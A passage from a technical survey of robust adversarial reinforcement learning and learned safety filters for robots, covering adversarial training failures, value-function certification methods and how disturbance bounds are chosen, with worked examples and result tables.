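Zhang and colleagues link the first failure to H-infinity control by showing that the adversary has a well-defined best reply if the controller's H-infinity norm is below 1. This norm measures how strongly the system amplifies disturbances. With the weights used in the cost, it is about 1.33 for *k* = 4.6 and 0.95 for *k* = 6.6. If the norm starts below 1, a different training schedule also avoids the second failure. The adversary trains until it reaches its best reply, the controller takes one small step, and the cycle repeats. Zhang and colleagues proved that this procedure reaches the equilibrium and keeps the norm below 1 throughout.

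A designer whose first controller has too high a norm can try small changes to it before introducing the adversary, keeping those that lower the norm. In a simulation, this allowed training to succeed from a start at *k* = 4.6. But the proof covers only linear systems with linear policies, and there is no comparable guarantee for the neural networks that control a simulated walker.

### Opponents that are too predictable, too strong or too weak

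A controller can also learn to beat one particular opponent. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always chooses north wind, the robot learns to lean north all the time, which works against that adversary but may make the robot fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south. Adding random noise to the adversary's chosen force doesn't solve the problem, because the noise mostly cancels out and the robot never has to prepare for a steady wind from either side.

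In a test that swapped opponents between training runs, controllers trained against a single adversary earned high rewards against it but did very badly against adversaries from other runs, which had the same disturbance bound. The reward at the end of training had therefore greatly overstated the controllers' robustness.

An overly strong opponent can prevent learning. If the adversary knocks a walking robot over in the first second regardless of the robot's actions, every action earns the same reward and the learning algorithm gets no signal for improving the controller. This can happen even when a good controller exists. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* points out that knocking over an unstable machine is often easier to learn than keeping it upright. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) also traces unstable training to adversaries that learn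 faster than the controller. In Wu and colleagues' walking task, the original method left the robot in states with a low torso and almost no forward speed for much of its training.

The opponent can also stay too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), on training humanoid robots, warns that an adversary in a zero-sum game may stop improving, so the controller overfits to weak attacks. Making the adversary weaker everywhere would therefore worsen this problem while solving another. The researchers gave the adversary a separate reward for causing safety failures, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

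### Limiting attacks to the robot's own actions

*Action-robust* training, which Tessler, Efroni and Mannor introduced in 2019, lets the adversary change only the controller's actions. Vinitsky and colleagues used a version in which the robot carries out *a* + *d*, where each motor command *a* lies between −1 and 1 and the disturbance *d* between −0.25 and 0.25. This always leaves the controller three quarters of each motor's range. The designer also doesn't have to decide which parts of the robot's body the adversary may push.

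However, many real errors do not act through the motors. A heavy backpack changes how the whole body moves, and a slippery patch changes the force on one foot. A disturbance of a quarter of the motor range may not reproduce either effect, so a controller could withstand every allowed disturbance and still fail on a wet floor.

### Using several opponents

To prevent overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues trained one controller against several adversaries with different random starting points, picking one at random for each run. If the robot learns to lean north, an adversary that pushes from the south gains an advantage, so the robot eventually has to prepare for pushes from both directions. The table shows average rewards on test robots with altered friction, which the controllers had not encountered in training. *Domain randomisation* draws the mass and friction at random for each training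 run, without using an adversary.

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant (four legs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Three adversaries were better than one on every robot, but only slightly for the ant. Adding more adversaries did not always help, possibly because each then got less training. Domain randomisation did best on two robots and by far the worst on the half-cheetah, where the controller did well at low friction at the expense of the rest of the range. With a different range of frictions, domain randomisation was the most robust method on the half-cheetah too. A designer who knows which quantities are uncertain, and roughly by how much, may therefore not need an adversary.

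In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) train *m* adversaries and have the controller maximise its average return against the *k* most harmful ones, with *k* chosen separately from *m*. If five adversaries leave the controller with returns of 100, 300, 500, 600 and 700, its score is 100 with *k* = 1, which is the worst case, and 200 with *k* = 2. With *k* = 5, which corresponds to Vinitsky and colleagues' method, it is 440. A middle value of *k* emphasises bad cases without letting a single extreme attack determine the score. In simulations, Dong and colleagues' controllers were more robust than those trained against the average of all the adversaries.

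But averaging makes the objective less pessimistic only while the adversaries differ. If each one found the most harmful attack, all five returns would be 100, and so would their average for any *k*. The method therefore relies on some adversaries missing that attack. Dong and colleagues argue that few adversaries are needed to approximate the worst case, about 1/ε for an error of ε. But their theorem gives this number as a minimum, so it doesn't show that this many are enough.

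### Making the opponent pay

Another remedy is to penalize the adversary for the disturbances it uses. Its reward becomes −*r* − λ|*d*|², where λ sets the size of the penalty. If each unit of force reduces the controller's reward by 10 points, the adversary gains 10*d* − λ*d*² from a force *d*, and its best choice is *d* = 5/λ. Doubling λ halves the force. The linear example of Zhang and colleagues includes such a penalty, and it showed that the penalty must not give the controller a reason to provoke heavily penalized attacks.

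Some methods change the limit during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) adjusts it so that the controller faces progressively harder conditions. *Taming the Adversary* leaves the reward unchanged and scores the ratio of cost to disturbance, so a larger force benefits the adversary only if it does proportionally more harm.

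For linear problems, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) combines random noise with an adversary whose average power is limited. Removing the adversary gives the ordinary controller for average conditions, and removing the noise gives H-infinity control, so changing the power limit moves the design between the two. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the fact that, in these problems, the best controller against a hypothetical adversary is also the best one for a designer who gives extra weight to unlucky outcomes.

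Even when its force is penalized, the adversary still attacks hardest where it does the most harm. On a narrow bridge, for example, where each unit of force lowers the robot's score by 100 points instead of 10, the adversary's best force is ten times as large. The controller therefore faces the strongest attacks where it is least likely to recover.

Wu and colleagues set the adversary's reward to −(*r* + *R*(*s*)), where *R*(*s*) measures how close the robot is to falling, for example by how far its torso has sunk below a set height. The adversary loses reward when the robot stumbles, so it tends to attack less when the robot is close to falling. In their walking task, this produced higher and steadier returns than adversaries that ignored the risk or attacked harder in risky states. However, the controller also gets less practice at surviving a push when the robot has already lost its balance.

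### Attacks that preserve part of the reward

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the adversary by how much of the task it leaves achievable. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. An attack is *α-reward-preserving* for that state and action if

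*Q* under the attack ≥ *Q*_worst + α(*Q*_nominal − *Q*_worst),

where *Q*_nominal is the value without an attack and *Q*_worst the value under the strongest attack in the uncertainty set. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the gap between these two values that must remain achievable. If the nominal value is 100 and the worst-case value 20, then α = 0.3 means that a controller adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44. At α = 0 every attack in the set is allowed, and at α = 1 the adversary may not reduce the achievable return at all. A strong push may be acceptable in an open field, where the robot can recover, while only a weak one is acceptable on the bridge.

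The choice of α determines how much normal performance the controller will sacrifice for safety. Suppose the bridge is worth 100 normally and 20 under attack, while a detour is worth 60 in either case. At α = 0.3, the bridge is worth about 44 overall, so the controller takes the detour. At α = 0.6, it is worth about 68, so the controller crosses. In general, the controller chooses the safer option when the gain in the worst case exceeds roughly α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal conditions. This factor is 0.43 for α = 0.3 and 1.5 for α = 0.6.

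Schott and colleagues illustrate the method in a small grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and earns 1 for reaching the top-left corner, but some squares end the run with a reward of −1. The adversary can change the probabilities of where each move leads. Ordinary dynamic programming, which ignores the adversary, finds a path to the goal. With the standard robust method and a rather large uncertainty set, the agent never goes to the goal, because wandering safely earns zero and an attempt that ends in a trap more than half the time earns less than zero on average. With α = 0.3 and the same uncertainty set, the agent reaches the goal.

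The standard policy is right if the adversary can do everything in the uncertainty set. The α-limited policy reaches the goal because it assumes that attacks always leave some of the reward within reach, but a real disturbance may leave none. If the uncertainty set is so large that the strongest attack destroys all the reward everywhere, the limited adversary only rescales the rewards. The best policy is then the same as with no adversary, so the agent has no incentive to take a safer route.

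For larger problems, the method trains another neural network to estimate how strong an attack can be in each state while preserving enough reward. Schott and colleagues tested this on the half-cheetah with attacks on its observations and left attacks on its motion for future work. Controllers trained at a fixed attack strength did well mainly at that strength. The controller trained with α = 0.6 did better than one trained with random strengths, with and without attacks at test time. The test used only one robot and three training runs per setting. The full adversary in the grid changed how the agent moved, so the two experiments support the method for different kinds of attack.

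### What a robust return establishes

The *robust return* of a controller is its average return against an adversary trained to reduce it. For a fixed controller π and a trained adversary ν̂,

min over ν of *R*(π, ν) ≤ *R*(π, ν̂),

where *R* is the expected return and the minimum covers every adversary allowed by the disturbance bound. The trained adversary is only one of these, so the true worst case is at least as bad as the measured one and may be much worse. A safety certificate needs the opposite, a number below which the result cannot fall. More training or more adversaries can reveal further weaknesses, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Vinitsky and colleagues' swaps show how misleading the number can be when it comes from the controller's own training partner. Training a new adversary against the frozen controller, as Pinto and Wu and their colleagues did, is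 a better test but still only gives an upper limit on the worst-case return.

Even the exact worst-case return would not establish safety, because it is an average in which faster walking can make up for a rare fall. The adversary may also learn to slow the robot down instead of knocking it over, if that reduces the return more. ISAACS and related methods avoid both problems by training both players on the smallest safety margin along the trajectory, but a learned adversary can still fail to find the worst attack.

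## What a learned safety filter can and cannot certify

Methods that train on the smallest margin use an update rule adapted from the Isaacs equation, and the resulting filters keep four-legged robots with 36 state variables from falling. However, the guarantee of an exact solution does not automatically apply to these learned filters.

### An update rule for the smallest margin

A grid solver for the Isaacs equation starts from *V* = *g* and lowers the values until they converge to the correct solution. A neural network starts from arbitrary values, so training can settle on one of the equation's wrong solutions. Suppose the network assigns −100 to every state, and no actual margin is that low. The smaller of the present margin and the best next value is then −100 everywhere, which satisfies the equation, so training leaves the wrong values unchanged.

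In 2019, Fisac and others removed the wrong solutions with a discount factor γ, for systems without a disturbance. With an adversary, the update becomes

*V*(*x*) ← (1 − γ)*g*(*x*) + γ min{ *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)) }.

One can read this as a game that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, the game lasts ten seconds on average.

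*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this update is a *contraction*. If two value functions differ by at most *e* in any state, they differ by at most γ*e* after one update, because taking a maximum or minimum cannot widen the largest gap. Repeating the update therefore leads to the same solution from any starting guess. With γ = 0.99, about 460 updates of all the states reduce the error to 1 percent of its initial size. The paper also proves that the solution approaches the true safety value function as γ approaches 1.

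For any γ below 1, the solution overestimates safety, because mixing in the present margin can only raise the value. The toy car that starts 5 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second has a true value of −1. Its discounted value is −0.90 with γ = 0.99 but +0.81 with γ = 0.8, so a filter using γ = 0.8 would wrongly classify the car as safe.

The convergence proof for the full learning algorithm covers only systems with finitely many states and actions, where a program can store a separate value for each state. In a neural network, correcting the value of one state also changes the values of others.

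### ISAACS and its leaderboard

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains three neural networks with a version of this update. The *critic* estimates the smallest margin that follows if the controller picks *u* and the adversary picks *d* in state *x*. The controller's network shifts toward inputs that the critic scores higher, and the adversary's network toward inputs that the critic scores lower. The adversary's network gets several updates for each controller update, so it stays close to a best reply. This matches the second-mover advantage that the Isaacs equation gives the adversary.

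To keep the controller from overfitting to one opponent, the program also maintains a leaderboard of controllers and adversaries from earlier stages of training. It periodically adds the current pair, plays them against the saved opponents, and drops the worst performers. Each training run uses an adversary drawn from the leaderboard, and adversaries that win more often are more likely to be drawn.

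Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated small car that had to avoid five obstacles on a narrow road. The problem had only five state variables, so a grid could provide an accurate solution for comparison. The grid held 91 million values in 0.7 gigabytes, while the networks took up 284 kilobytes.

The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4 percent and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4 percent. Against the worst-case disturbance from the grid, the learned controller failed from 10.4 percent of the truly safe states. The learned adversary was also imperfect, and simulating it against the controller wrongly predicted safety in 12 percent of the states from which the controller could be made to fail.

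### Two errors in opposite directions

Let π̂ be the learned controller, ν̂ the learned adversary and *J* the smallest margin when two given players meet. The margin in a contest between the learned players is

*J*(π̂, ν̂) = *V* − [*V* − min over ν of *J*(π̂, ν)] + [*J*(π̂, ν̂) − min over ν of *J*(π̂, ν)].

Neither bracket can be negative. The first is what the controller loses by playing worse than the best controller, which makes the filter too cautious. The second is the harm the adversary fails to do, which makes the filter too optimistic. A critic adds its own errors, which can make the filter either too cautious or too optimistic.

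The braking car illustrates both. At 20 metres per second, with a braking limit of 8 and a disturbance bound of 4, it needs 50 metres to stop in the worst case. Suppose the learned controller brakes at only *b* and the learned adversary pushes with only *p*. The simulated stopping distance is then 200/(*b* − *p*), so the filter intervenes at that distance. But the real disturbance can still reach 4, and this controller would then need 200/(*b* − 4) to stop.

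| Learned braking *b* | Learned push *p* | Filter steps in at (m) | Distance the controller really needs (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| 7 | 4 | 67 | 67 |
| 8 | 2 | 33 | 50 |
| 7 | 3 | 50 | 67 |

With a weak controller, the filter intervenes 17 metres too early but the car always stops, while with a weak adversary it intervenes too late. A network can make one of these errors on level roads and the other on hills, so a learned filter can be both too cautious and unsafe. The critic in ISAACS also made both kinds of error.

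In the last row, the errors cancel, so the filter steps in at exactly the right distance, but the car still hits the wall because its fallback policy cannot brake hard enough. A designer therefore has to compare the learned safe set with the true one and also test the fallback policy.

### What better training can guarantee

MAGICS, a training method from Wang and colleagues, addresses the tendency of the two players to cycle instead of settling. It treats training as a leader-follower game in which the critic leads, the controller follows, and the adversary moves last. When the critic adjusts its estimates, it accounts for how both players will change in response. The adversary also learns faster than the controller.

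Wang and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to a local equilibrium if training starts close enough to one, the adversary learns faster than the controller by a large enough factor, and the critic learns much more slowly than both. At such an equilibrium, the adversary cannot do more harm by changing its policy slightly. A completely different attack might still do far more, so convergence does not rule out the second error.

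The MAGICS paper tests its method on a pendulum that an adversary tries to knock over. With a simple learning algorithm, the MAGICS controller won 67 to 79 percent of games, depending on the adversary, compared with 53 to 60 percent for ordinary training. With a stronger algorithm, MAGICS won 63 to 81 percent and ordinary training won 60 to 80 percent, so little of the advantage remained. On a real four-legged robot, a MAGICS filter withstood pulls of more than 120 newtons from a person throughout a 25-second test. An ISAACS filter failed at a lower peak force, but the comparison is inexact because a person cannot pull exactly the same way twice.

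### Playing out the contest while the robot walks

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses both learned players during operation. Before the robot carries out a proposed action, a physics simulator runs that action for one step and then switches to the learned fallback policy, while the learned adversary attacks throughout. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

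The stable stance matters because a robot that is still upright when the simulation ends may be about to fall. In simulated tests with short horizons, a filter that checked only for falls did worse than no filter. The filter that required a stable stance had no failures at any horizon, but it hindered the robot more when the horizon was short.

A single simulated contest would be enough if the adversary were the worst possible. Nguyen and colleagues tested how well a learned adversary can substitute for the worst one. They trained with forces of up to 50 newtons, then had people pull on a real four-legged robot as it walked. They also tested it on uneven ground, which the training had not included. The critic filter in the table uses only the critic's estimate, without simulation.

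| | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling: runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pulling: attacks withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Lowest peak force in a failed run | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| Uneven ground: runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Uneven ground: average time of successful runs | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

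With the gameplay filter, the robot fell only when the force exceeded the disturbance bound, while the critic filter failed within the bound. But the gameplay filter made the robot take two and a half times as long to cross the uneven ground as in successful runs without a filter.

On a second robot, a weak walking policy fell in all ten runs without the filter but stayed upright in eight with it. The manufacturer's own walking controller stayed upright in seven. Neither the filtered policy nor the manufacturer's controller fell in any run where the pulls stayed within the bound. The filter greatly improved the weak policy, but the result was hardly better than a good commercial controller.

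A fallback policy trained on random disturbances was less robust than one trained against an adversary. It withstood only 43 newtons from one direction, less than the bound, while the adversarially trained policy withstood more than 100 newtons in every direction tested.

How the filter intervenes also matters. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a smooth filter, which limits how fast the learned value may fall. On a simulated four-legged robot facing a learned adversary, all 50 runs with this filter were safe, compared with 38 percent for a filter that switches at the edge of the safe set and 16 percent without a filter. With an exact value function, the switching filter would also have been safe from any safe start. Errors in the learned values probably harm it more because it intervenes only when no margin is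 left.

### A touchdown game

In September 2026, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested whether a safety filter makes a robot easier to beat (*Turning Safety into Competence*). In their simulated game, two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The filter was first trained with MAGICS, without regard to the score. The playing policy was then trained with the filter switched on, so that it could learn which moves the filter would change. The accompanying theorem concerns *perfect* filters, which allow every safe action and block every unsafe one. If two policies form an equilibrium in the game with such filters, the resulting behaviour is also an equilibrium among all safe policies. A perfect filter therefore does not make a player exploitable by opponents who also play safely.

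With the learned filter, the robot broke a safety rule in 10 percent of the simulated games. The table compares the filter with two of the other methods in the tournament. One ends a training run at the first violation, and the other adjusts a penalty to keep violations within a budget.

| Training | Games won | Games without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter on | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Ending at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% |
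| Ending at a violation, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Adjustable penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% |
| Adjustable penalty, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter after training made the robots safer but did little to improve their win rates, and it lowered one of them. The robots' policies kept proposing moves that the filter had to override. So the performance lost to a filter depends partly on whether the policy has learned to work with it.

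Wu and colleagues also had a real robot play against a person in a version of the game with one attacker and one defender. In ten trials per role, the robot scored seven times as attacker, with two violations, and stopped the person seven times as defender, with one violation. The best rival method succeeded five times as attacker and six as defender, but the difference is too small to show much with so few trials. Another rival committed no violations as defender because it stayed out of the person's way, and it never stopped them from scoring.

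### Checking every disturbance instead of one

A safety filter can keep its guarantee with a weak learned controller, which only makes it cautious, but not with a weak learned adversary, which makes it unsafe. Hsu and colleagues therefore kept the learned controller in the final version of their filter and discarded the learned adversary.

This filter simulates the car taking the proposed action and then following the learned controller, assuming no disturbance. It adds a feedback rule that steers the car back toward the simulated path, and computes a tube containing every position where an allowed disturbance could push the car. If the tube misses all the obstacles, the filter allows the action. If not, the car follows the last path that passed the check. The guarantee lasts as long as the simulated path, or indefinitely if the tube ends among states where the car can remain safe, such as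 at rest.

Hsu and colleagues compared filters from 395 starting states, using the worst-case disturbance from the grid. The filter based on the sign of the critic's estimate was safe in 94 percent of runs, the one that simulated a contest between the learned players in 99 percent, and the one that used the tube in all of them. The critic-based filter also reached 100 percent when it intervened at a value of 0.05 instead of zero, but nobody could have known the right threshold without testing. The learned controller could succeed from every starting state tested, so the test left out the safe states from which it would fail.

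The tube's guarantee made the filter more conservative. Nguyen and colleagues report that it overrode five times as often as a least-restrictive filter based on the grid solution. The proof also requires a bound on the error from approximating the car's motion with linear equations. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues enlarged the disturbance bound by 5 percent to allow for this error, but that margin is a rule of thumb and has not been proven to cover it.

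### Training a value function to err on the safe side

Another approach is to make the learned value function err in only one direction. DeepReach, a widely used method, trains a neural network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. It penalises errors in both directions equally, so the learned value can easily be too high. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, November 2026) changes the training to push the learned value below the true value.

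Their method aims for a *subsolution*, a function that satisfies two conditions everywhere:

*V* ≤ *g* and *H*(*x*, ∇*V*) − ∂*V*/∂τ ≥ 0.

The exact solution must also make one of these conditions an equality at every point. A subsolution does not have to, but it never exceeds the guaranteed margin. The second condition means that the controller can keep *V* from falling. Because *V* never exceeds the actual margin *g*, *g* then never drops below the initial value of *V*.

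ConDR builds the first condition into the network by subtracting a positive quantity from *g*. For the second, it penalises the network wherever the left side is less than a small margin ε that leaves room for training errors. Calling every state unsafe would also satisfy both conditions, so another penalty pushes the network toward the largest subsolution. Givens and colleagues proved that the exact solution of this stricter problem is at most ετ below the true value, where τ is the time horizon.

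They tested the learned functions as switching filters. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision and, in brackets, the share of time steps on which the filter intervened.

| System | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables, simple pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6% (5.4%) | 0.0% (5.5%) |
| Same, learned adversary | 21.5% | 4.0% (7.4%) | 0.4% (6.9%) |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables, simple pursuer | 14.0% | 3.4% (3.8%) | 2.1% (3.7%) |
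| Same, learned adversary | 16.0% | 9.8% (6.0%) | 7.8% (6.2%) |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables, no adversary | 15.5% | 12.6% (5.2%) | 4.2% (5.2%) |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables, no adversary | 8.5% | 8.1% (0.6%) | 5.2% (1.4%) |

ConDR had fewer collisions than DeepReach in every row and, except on the quadrotor, intervened about as often. Making DeepReach intervene earlier was a worse solution. On the three-variable problem, this change prevented all collisions with the simple pursuer, but DeepReach then intervened 60 to 80 percent more than ConDR.

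A larger ε also protected against errors in the model. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed, collision rates stayed steady until the relative error in speed reached about ε. However, the learned safe set became less accurate roughly in proportion to ε.

All the two-aircraft runs in the table started from states known to be safe, so a perfect filter would have prevented every collision. The 7.8 percent in the six-variable problem therefore measures how far the trained network falls short of a certificate. The theorem describes the exact solution, which training approximates. In the six-variable problem, the network's values were at or below the true ones in 99 percent of states.

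### Verifying a controller that relies on cameras

A designer can also leave a learned controller unchanged and compute its worst-case outcome. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2026) does this for controllers that rely on imperfect sensors, treating the sensors, the program that estimates the state and the controller as a single system. Because the controller is fixed, the reachability analysis only has to find the most harmful allowed errors, not the controller's best response to them.

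The case studies are a taxiing aircraft and a rover that navigates with a neural network. This approach removes the need to trust a learned adversary, but it still requires a bound on the sensor errors and a reachability problem small enough to solve accurately.

### What a batch of tests can certify

For larger systems, designers can bound the errors statistically. *Conformal prediction* uses a sample of past errors to bound future ones, without assuming any particular distribution. Suppose a designer draws *n* starting states at random and runs the filter from each against a trained adversary. For each run, the designer records how far the learned value overstated the actual smallest margin, then sets aside the *m* largest errors. Let δ be the largest error that remains. The probability that more than a share η of all states have errors above δ is at most

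β = Σ C(*n*, *i*) η*ⁱ*(1 − η)*ⁿ*⁻*ⁱ*, summed from *i* = 0 to *m*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. This is the binomial probability of drawing at most *m* such states in *n* tries if their true share is η.

With 300 runs and no errors set aside, η = 0.01 gives β = 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. If the largest error was 0.4 metres, the designer can say with 95 percent confidence that the learned value overstates the margin by more than 0.4 metres in at most 1 percent of states. Setting aside the largest error may reduce δ, but β rises to 0.20, so confidence drops to 80 percent. Restoring it to 95 percent would take 473 runs instead of 300.

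The large errors in the remaining 1 percent of states may all be near the edge of the safe set, where the filter has to act. If 5 percent of states are near that edge, the learned value could be wrong in a fifth of them.

The guarantee covers only the opponent used in the tests, because the tests drew random starting states but kept the same opponent throughout. Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second. The learned controller brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the learned adversary pushes the car forward at 2, so the filter steps in 40 metres from the wall. The car stops in time in all 300 tests, which supports a failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But if the adversary pushes at 4, which is also allowed, the car needs 67 metres to stop and hits the wall every time. Even a million tests against the weaker push would not reveal this failure. Drawing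 a new opponent at random from a collection for each test would extend the guarantee to the average opponent in that collection, but not to the worst one allowed.

Givens and colleagues did not have to choose an opponent because they tested the variational inequality itself, using a bound that Lin and Bansal had applied to simulated runs. The Hamiltonian contains the worst allowed disturbance, so each test covers every allowed disturbance at the sampled state and time. They drew 200,000 samples and set aside the 1,863 largest violations, which gives a bound that holds for 99 percent of the sampled domain with 99.9 percent confidence. A certificate would require the bound to hold everywhere. An adversary could deliberately steer an aircraft into the uncovered 1 percent, even if random wind seldom carried it there.

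## Fitting the adversary to evidence

Every filter and certificate described so far assumes a given disturbance bound. Choosing a good bound is partly an empirical question. Designers have based it on measured disturbances, the opponent's observed behaviour, agreements about what behaviour is reasonable, and what a statistical test could have detected.

### Measuring the disturbance

Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor learned its disturbance bound in flight. They modelled its vertical acceleration as the sum of thrust, gravity and an unknown disturbance that depends on height and speed. Subtracting thrust and gravity from the measured acceleration gives the disturbance at the current state.

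A *Gaussian process* extends these measurements to states the quadrotor has not visited. This statistical method assumes that similar states have similar disturbances. For each state *x*, it gives an estimate *m*(*x*) of the disturbance and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which is small near past measurements and large far from them. The 95 percent bound runs from *m*(*x*) − 1.96σ(*x*) to *m*(*x*) + 1.96σ(*x*). For example, if the estimate is −0.3 metres per second squared and the standard deviation is 0.2, the bound runs from about −0.7 to 0.1.

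In one experiment, the quadrotor started with a disturbance bound of ±1.5 everywhere. After 10 seconds of flight, the computer fitted a new bound and took about two seconds to recompute the safe set. The new set was too large because the bound rested on too few measurements, but the running check on the model kept the quadrotor from hitting the ground. After each measurement, the check recalculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies inside the bound. This probability starts at 95 percent, and the fallback policy takes over when it drops below a chosen threshold. Once 20 seconds of data had produced a better bound, the quadrotor returned to its planned path, with a less restrictive safe set than the one it started with.

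The fan experiment used the same check but with a fixed bound of ±2, which had easily covered the model's errors until then. The fan stood on the floor and pointed slightly upward, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. The check kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

A 95 percent bound at each state is much weaker than a 95 percent guarantee of safety. If the errors at 20 states were independent, the bound would hold at all of them with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. Errors at neighbouring states are related, so the true figure is higher but hard to calculate. Fisac and colleagues could compute the joint probability for only about 25 points at a time. Their experiments therefore used the local check, which limits the probability that the safety value is falling at the present moment but does not cover the rest of the flight.

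Engineers who have no equations for a system can train several neural networks on the same recordings and use the spread of the networks' predictions as a measure of uncertainty. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) sets the bound on prediction error to a chosen multiple of that spread. The bound depends on the control as well as the state, because the predictions may be close when a robot coasts but far apart when it steers. If they are so far apart that neither a left nor a right turn is sure to help, the best worst-case choice is not to steer. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and then the spread is small and the real error can lie outside the bound.

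Recomputing a safe set in flight is often too slow. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) instead computes a family of safe sets in advance by treating the bound as an extra, constant state variable. When conditions change, the system looks up the set for the new bound. The paper tests this on the two-aircraft problem, with an engine failure that halves the evader's maximum turn rate. An evader that kept using the old safe set collided with the pursuer, while one that switched to the new set narrowly escaped.

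But the evader's state was already unsafe by the new standard when the engine failed. Switching sets only delayed a collision, and the evader survived because the engine recovered in time. An updated bound therefore can't restore a guarantee if the system's state is already unsafe under that bound.

### Disturbances without physical units

Setting a bound is harder for a robot that works from camera images. Such robots increasingly use a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers called the *latent state* and predicts how an action will change that state. A designer cannot specify how far each of these numbers may move in the way they could specify the maximum strength of a gust.

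In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) let an adversary replace the world model's predicted probability distribution over the next latent state with a more harmful one. To keep the replacement plausible, they require it to stay within a certain distance of the original prediction and to mostly avoid latent states unlike any in the training data. They set both limits with conformal prediction on recordings held out of training.

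The first test of the method used a simulated car whose position drifts unpredictably, because the correct safe set for that car could be computed on a grid. The table shows how often the learned safe set was wrong.

| Adversary's limits | Safe states classified as unsafe | Unsafe states classified as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Distance limit halved | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Distance limit doubled | 73.3% | 0.7% |
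| Unfamiliar states allowed | 75.9% | 0.0% |

A designer who guessed the distance limit could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Halving the limit left more than a quarter of the dangerous states undetected, and doubling it made the car treat most safe states as dangerous.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to slide one block onto another without knowing the block's weight or friction. With one task policy, the robot succeeded in 44 percent of runs without a filter and 73 percent with the calibrated filter. When the adversary could also use unfamiliar latent states, the robot never finished the task and still failed in 43 percent of runs. On a real robot that had to serve a fried egg from spatulas of varying slipperiness, the calibrated filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

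### Inferring the opponent's type

Measurements of past disturbances are less useful when the disturbance comes from a person, because the next person may behave differently. But by watching a person, a robot can narrow down what they are likely to do.

In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider a self-driving car approaching someone crossing the road on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter. A pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, while a Segway rider can reach 8 metres per second but only in one direction. A car that allows for both must guard against every velocity from −8 to 2 metres per second.

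Whether the person is a pedestrian or a rider is their *type*, θ. The car keeps a *belief* *b*(θ), the probability it assigns to each type, and updates it after every movement. The *inferred control bound* contains all the actions available to the types that are still reasonably probable:

*D̂*(*x*, *b*) = the union of *D*_θ(*x*) over all types θ with *b*(θ) ≥ ε.

Here *D*_θ(*x*) is the set of actions available to type θ in state *x*, and ε is a threshold the designer chooses, 0.2 in the experiments. Suppose the car starts with even odds and then sees two movements that are each three times as likely for a pedestrian as for a rider. The probability of a rider falls from 50 percent to 25 and then to 10. Since 10 percent is below the threshold, the bound shrinks to speeds between −2 and 2.

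The guarantee depends on the *inference hypothesis* that the opponent's next action always lies within the inferred control bound. Here, this means a person can turn out to be a rider only if the car has already assigned that possibility a probability of at least 20 percent.

Simply discarding improbable types would be dangerous, because a type can become probable again. Hu and colleagues therefore add the belief to the state and solve the safety game for both together:

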